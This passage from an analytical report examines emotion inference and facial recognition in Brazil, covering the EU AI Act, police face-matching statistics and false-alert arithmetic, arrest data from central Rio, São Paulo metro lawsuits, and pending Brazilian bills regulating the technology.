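This fits awkwardly with their call for a ban. They warn against both extremes, but then write that emotion inference leaves no room for any degree of autonomy, which sounds very like the second. The best way to reconcile the two positions is probably to read the ban as a judgement about these systems, which take away people's usual ability to negotiate with whatever influences them. On that reading, the case for a ban should be weaker wherever a system leaves room to refuse or disagree.

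### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, which has served as a model for Brazilian legislators, bans emotion inference in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes it as high-risk elsewhere. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

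The ban would not have covered the doors, because a metro platform is not a school or, for passengers, a workplace. The Act does require operators to tell people when they are exposed to such a system. In Brazil, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, opposed a similar proposal in 2023. It argued that allowing emotion inference as long as people are informed means accepting it despite its risks, and called for a ban. Bruno and colleagues cite this position alongside their own.

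One of their two criticisms of the European text comes from a 2022 note by Access Now and other organisations. The note pointed out that the draft Act's definition of an emotion recognition system depended on biometric data capable of identifying someone. A company could measure the sweat on people's palms, which need not identify anybody, and claim that the rules did not apply. The final Act dropped identification from its definition of biometric data, so this gap is smaller than the 2024 paper suggests.

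The other criticism is of the exception for safety, which the authors translate as *segurança*, a word that also means "security". They fear that the exception could allow emotion inference in predictive policing. They are right that the ban does not stop the police from using it on the public, but that is because the ban covers only workplaces and schools, not because of the exception.

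## Facial recognition in policing and public spaces

The best-documented police use of facial recognition in Brazil is finding people with outstanding arrest warrants. Officers stop passers-by whose faces the software matches to a photograph of a wanted person, so a mistake is more serious here than it was at ViaQuatro's doors.

Bruno's 2022 chapter on algorithmic rationality briefly discusses a related practice, predictive surveillance, which uses patterns in past data to anticipate what people will do. In public security, Bruno saw a clear risk of condemning people in advance. People also have less room to negotiate, defend themselves or object, because this kind of power acts on something that has not happened yet. For example, a person can use an alibi to answer an accusation about last week's robbery, but not a prediction about next week's. Bruno called the ambition behind such systems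 a fantasy of control and thought it paranoid, citing the writer William Burroughs's view that a paranoiac wants to possess all the facts, including those that have not yet occurred.

The chapter mentions facial recognition only as a way to make emotions readable by machines, and does not discuss police cameras that match faces. The ban that Bruno and colleagues supported in 2024 was also on emotion inference. Bruno's argument doesn't automatically apply to police face matching, because the software only has to find someone for whom a court has already issued a warrant. A woman mistaken for a wanted person can show her identity card, but she would have no document to disprove a score that rated her likely to commit a crime.

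The argument about control applies better to policing, because software looking for one fugitive has to check everyone who walks past, and almost none of them have given the police any reason to check them.

### How far it has spread

In 2018 Bahia's police began using facial recognition to look for fugitives, and Rio de Janeiro adopted it at the 2019 Carnival, according to *Reconhecimento Facial*, a study of arrests in central Rio by Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2026). In October 2019 a federal ordinance made money from the National Public Security Fund available for video systems with facial recognition.

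Most of the national figures come from O Panóptico, a monitoring project at the Centro de Estudos de Segurança e Cidadania (CESeC), a research centre that favours a general ban. Around 2023, the news site Rápido no Ar reported that CESeC had found at least 195 projects, with some in every state. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey by CESeC and the federal public defenders' office (DPU), counted 337 active projects and 81 million Brazilians under potential surveillance. By the end of September 2025, there were 442 projects and 87 million people under potential surveillance, according to CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*.

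These numbers are a rough guide to scale. Projects can be of any size. In the count of 195, Goiás had 45 and the much larger state of São Paulo had 12, although the city of São Paulo had just ordered 20,000 cameras for a single programme, Smart Sampa. The rise from 337 to 442 within about five months may partly reflect better records or a wider definition, since the first figure covers "active" projects and the second covers projects that "use facial recognition techniques". CESeC does not explain in its presentations how it calculated the number of people potentially watched. It probably counted everyone living in the places that have a project, many of whom may never have passed a camera.

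The arrest figures, by contrast, are too low. CESeC identified 184 arrests in 2019 and 509 between 2019 and 2022, but Nunes told Rápido no Ar that the true number was much higher than CESeC could monitor. The Rio study supports this, because Ferreira and colleagues counted 248 arrests in a single police district in 2024, about half of what CESeC had found in the whole country over four years.

More than 90% of the people arrested in the 184 cases were Black. The newspaper Brasil de Fato cites a different total for 2019 from the research network Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, which counted 151 arrests in four states, with 90% of those arrested Black. The two counts probably overlap, so they are not independent confirmation of each other. Black people, who in Brazilian statistics include those who describe themselves as brown, make up a little over half of Brazil's population but about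 four-fifths of Bahia's. Because Bahia is one of the four states, a comparison with the national average overstates the disparity somewhat.

Nunes described a pattern of young Black people being arrested for non-violent crimes, mainly under the drug law. Arrest figures alone cannot show that the software was at fault. If courts issue warrants disproportionately against this group, even a system that made no mistakes would reproduce the disparity. Where the police put their cameras also affects who is arrested.

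Measuring the software's own bias would require error rates by race. Rápido no Ar and Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that software classifying people's gender had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Classifying gender is facial categorisation, so these figures do not measure how often a police system matches a face to the wrong warrant. Nunes says that studies from 2025 still find discriminatory bias despite technical progress, but does not name the studies.

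### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even software that is almost always right can produce mostly wrong alerts. Suppose that cameras scan the faces of a million people, 50 of whom are wanted. The software recognises 45 of the 50. It also wrongly matches one in every 10,000 of the others to someone on the list. (All of these figures are invented.)

Even with a false alert rate of one in 10,000, the software produces about 100 false alerts among the 999,950 people who are not wanted. The police receive 145 alerts in total, and only 45 of them, or 31%, are correct, because innocent passers-by outnumber wanted people by about 20,000 to one.

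The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the false-match rate. At one in 1,000, there would be about 1,000 false alerts, and only 4% of all alerts would be correct. At one in 100,000, there would be about ten false alerts, and 82% of all alerts would be correct. A supplier's claim of "99% accuracy" is therefore of little use to a police chief who wants to know how many innocent people officers will stop.

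A longer list also produces more false alerts, because the software compares each face with every photograph on it. If the list in the example had 1,000 names and the police extended it to 10,000, they could expect roughly ten times as many false alerts. Adding people wanted for minor offences therefore makes false alerts more likely for people who have committed no offence.

Police can reduce false alerts by requiring a closer resemblance, but then they miss more of the people they are looking for. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Rio's military police use a threshold of 77% similarity, which the manufacturer considers very high. This figure measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person.

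An analyst can also compare the two photographs before sending anyone out. Rio's police do this, so the results there show how the system performs after a human check.

### Arrests in central Rio

Ferreira and colleagues are officers in the military police, the force that runs Rio's system, and wrote their study for an officers' training course. They observed the monitoring room, interviewed managers and analysed records of alerts from 2024. The police had 173 licences for facial recognition cameras, which used software from the Russian company NtechLab. The system generated 3,145 alerts across Rio, and the study covers the 1,312 from one central district.

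| What happened after the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Police did not find the person | 753 | 57.4% |
| Police arrested the person | 248 | 18.9% |
| Police stopped the person but found no warrant | 139 | 10.6% |
| Police stopped the wrong person | 106 | 8.1% |
| System error or missing image | 58 | 4.4% |
| Police released a wanted person because of election rules | 8 | 0.6% |

The police have a good case based on these figures. Officers stopped 501 people and arrested about half of them. The arrests accounted for more than a third of the 699 warrants police served in the district that year, the highest total since the series began in 2012. Those arrested included 42 people wanted for robbery, ten for homicide and three for femicide.

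The study compares this with Operação Segurança Presente, a programme of street patrols in the same area. Its officers stopped 53,218 people and made 86 arrests or other captures under warrants, about one for every 618 stops. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that facial recognition was 309 times as effective.

That comparison is less impressive than it sounds. Officers responding to an alert are looking for a particular person listed as wanted in a database, while patrols stop people for many reasons, so the alerts should lead to more fugitives per stop. The figure also leaves out the 753 people whom the police did not find.

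The argument would be stronger if alerts replaced ordinary stops. Two stops per arrest would be a great improvement on 618, especially for people whom officers tend to regard as suspicious. Ferreira and colleagues make the related point that the system makes stops less subjective. But they do not show that it led patrols to stop fewer people, and if it did not, the 501 stops were in addition to the ordinary ones.

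Nearly half of the people stopped after an alert, 245 of 501, either were not the wanted person or had no outstanding warrant. The 106 cases of mistaken identity are 21% of all stops, a much lower share than in the invented example, but an analyst had still failed to catch them. The true number of false matches was probably higher, because nobody knows who the 753 missing people were. If the same proportion were mismatches, there would be about 160 more.

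In the other 139 cases, the police found the person they were looking for, but the records were wrong. Ferreira and colleagues blame inconsistent databases, which a better algorithm would not fix. This problem is closer to Bruno's concern about defence than an ordinary false match is. Someone whose warrant a court has cancelled can prove this to one officer and still set off an alert at the next camera if nobody has corrected the record.

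An innocent person who is falsely matched has to convince the police that they are not a fugitive, and this may happen repeatedly if they closely resemble someone on the list. Ferreira and colleagues are therefore too quick to argue that releasing the person immediately cancels out any violation of their rights. The police records included race as the officers perceived it, but the study's results do not break down false matches by race, so they can't settle the dispute about bias either.

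More arrests also do not necessarily mean less crime. Of the 248 people arrested, 148 owed child support. Collecting child support is a legitimate aim, but most people do not have it in mind when a government promises safer streets. In São Paulo, a CESeC study of Smart Sampa used difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changes over time in places with and without a policy. According to Nunes, the cameras cost R$10 million a month and made no significant difference to the city's crime indicators. This does not rule out a small effect or contradict the Rio study, which measured arrests.

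Critics also point to what else the money could have bought. Nunes cites towns in Bahia that received facial recognition although sanitation services reached fewer than 5% of households in some of them. Whether this is a poor use of funds depends partly on whether a town could have spent the same grant on sewers. If the money came from a security budget, it presumably could not, and the objection applies more to the federal government than to the mayor.

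### Security cameras on the metro

In 2022, while the ViaQuatro case was still on appeal, IDEC sued again over cameras on the metro. This time the defendant was the Companhia do Metropolitano de São Paulo, the state company that runs Line 3 and several others, and the cameras were for security. IDEC's co-plaintiffs were the state and federal public defenders' offices and two civil society groups, Intervozes and Article 19 (Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo, 2022).

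The plaintiffs argued in their opening petition, *Petição inicial ação civil pública* (2022), that the company had bought its system through an international tender without meeting the requirements of several laws. They treated passengers' facial data as sensitive under the LGPD, which was now in force, and relied on older rules against discrimination and the abuse of rights in public services. Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022) reported that Sheila de Carvalho of Article 19 hoped for a precedent beyond the metro, because courts were still working out how to apply the LGPD.

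Judge Cynthia Thomé granted part of the injunction in March. The company could install the equipment but could not run the system that captured and processed biometric data for facial recognition, according to the record of its appeal at the Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo. The judge's reasons included a lack of information for passengers about the risks and the absence of a proper impact assessment, as reported in Biometric Update's *Court orders suspension of facial recognition use in São Paulo metro*. (That article names ViaQuatro as the system's operator, but the court papers name the state company.)

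A company can remedy both failings by writing an assessment and informing passengers, so the injunction, like the ViaQuatro judgment before it, was not a general ban on the technology.

On 21 November 2022, eight months after the injunction, Governor Rodrigo Garcia launched the system on Line 3. It had about 1,400 cameras in 18 stations, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil deploys ISS facial recognition to secure São Paulo metro*, and the company planned to extend it to Lines 1 and 2 within 18 months. Garcia said the cameras would improve security and help find missing people.

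The launch is hard to reconcile with an order that allowed installation but not use. A court may have lifted or narrowed the order, or the company may have first used only the system's other functions, such as tracking objects and measuring passenger flow. Biometric Update mentioned the earlier ruling but did not explain what happened to it. As of December 2026, it is unclear how the lawsuit ended.

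The system also alerts security staff to "suspicious activity" in real time, a function that fits Bruno's argument better than the search for fugitives does. If the software treats lingering on a platform as suspicious, staff may act on what they think a person is about to do, even if that person hasn't done anything.

### New rules for the cameras

Both metro lawsuits relied on laws that apply to companies providing a service. The police are harder to sue on this basis because the LGPD excludes data processing done solely for public security and leaves it to a separate law. The boundary between private services and public security is not always clear. In Rio, for example, private transport operators have given the military police access to more than 1,000 cameras in stations and on roads, according to Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*.

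Digital-rights groups want the separate law to prohibit facial recognition in public security. In June 2022 the Senate received Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* (2022), an open letter calling for a total ban. Legislators have instead chosen to permit the technology under conditions.

The national AI bill, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate on 10 December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies, as reported in Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). It would prohibit real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions. In Nunes's summary, the police could use it when strictly necessary to prevent a concrete threat or to find a crime victim or a particular person suspected of a serious crime. Another exception covers missing people.

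A rule that actually limited facial recognition to serious crime would change police practice considerably, since most of the arrests in central Rio were for unpaid child support. The researchers at CESeC and the federal public defenders' office do not expect the bill to do this. They considered it "a broad authorisation" in practice because it has so many exceptions, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). Nunes objects that the bill does not define "serious crime" or "strictly necessary", and proposes a general ban, with a separate law required for any exception.

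A second bill, PL 1828/2023, deals with facial recognition directly and goes further towards permitting it. The version listed for a vote in July 2026 would allow facial recognition cameras in bus, train and metro stations, on platforms, inside carriages, on public streets and in public buildings, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). Public bodies could form partnerships with transport companies. Searches for a missing person would require a formal request from a relative or an authority, a time limit and an auditable process.

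The same text prohibits "mass surveillance", but it is unclear what this would exclude. The bill expressly allows cameras on platforms, and a camera that compares every face on a busy platform with a list of wanted people is mass surveillance in the ordinary sense. The prohibition might still stop the police from keeping a record of everyone's movements, depending on how the final law or the courts define the term.

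The bill has since moved from the Chamber to the Senate, where it was awaiting referral on 1 September 2026, according to the Senate's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023). If it became law in its July form, a metro operator could have a clear legal basis for identifying passengers on the platforms where ViaQuatro once measured their moods. The bill would probably not cover the interactive doors themselves, because it concerns biometric identification.

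Facial recognition in schools has met more resistance. In August 2026, a precautionary measure suspended its use for recording pupils' attendance in Paraná, a state in southern Brazil (Brasil de Fato, *Uso de reconhecimento facial para registrar presença de alunos é suspenso*, 2026). Prosecutors alleged that the system violated the LGPD, while people at the schools complained that it was faulty and impractical. Schools cannot easily claim the public security exemption for taking attendance, and teachers can easily call out the names instead.
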